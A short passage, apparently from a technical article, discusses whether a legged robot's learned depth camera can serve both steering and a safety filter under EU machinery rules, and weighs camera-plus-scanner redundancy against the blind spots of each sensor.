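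These requirements alone do not rule out using one camera for both steering and safety. But EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, notes that the Regulation is also meant to cover AI modules that use learning techniques to ensure safety functions. A learned depth model that supplies a filter's only obstacle map seems to be such a module. A manufacturer may find it easier to leave the safety function to a scanner and use the learned model only to improve the route.

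A separate scanner has its own blind spots. In tests by Kulkarni and colleagues, a legged robot with a laser scanner still hit thin wires, table edges and narrow poles. A depth camera can detect some of these obstacles, and a filter that counts floor as free only when both sensors show it as free accounts for obstacles that either one detects. But if only the camera can detect a table edge, a false camera image can still hide it.
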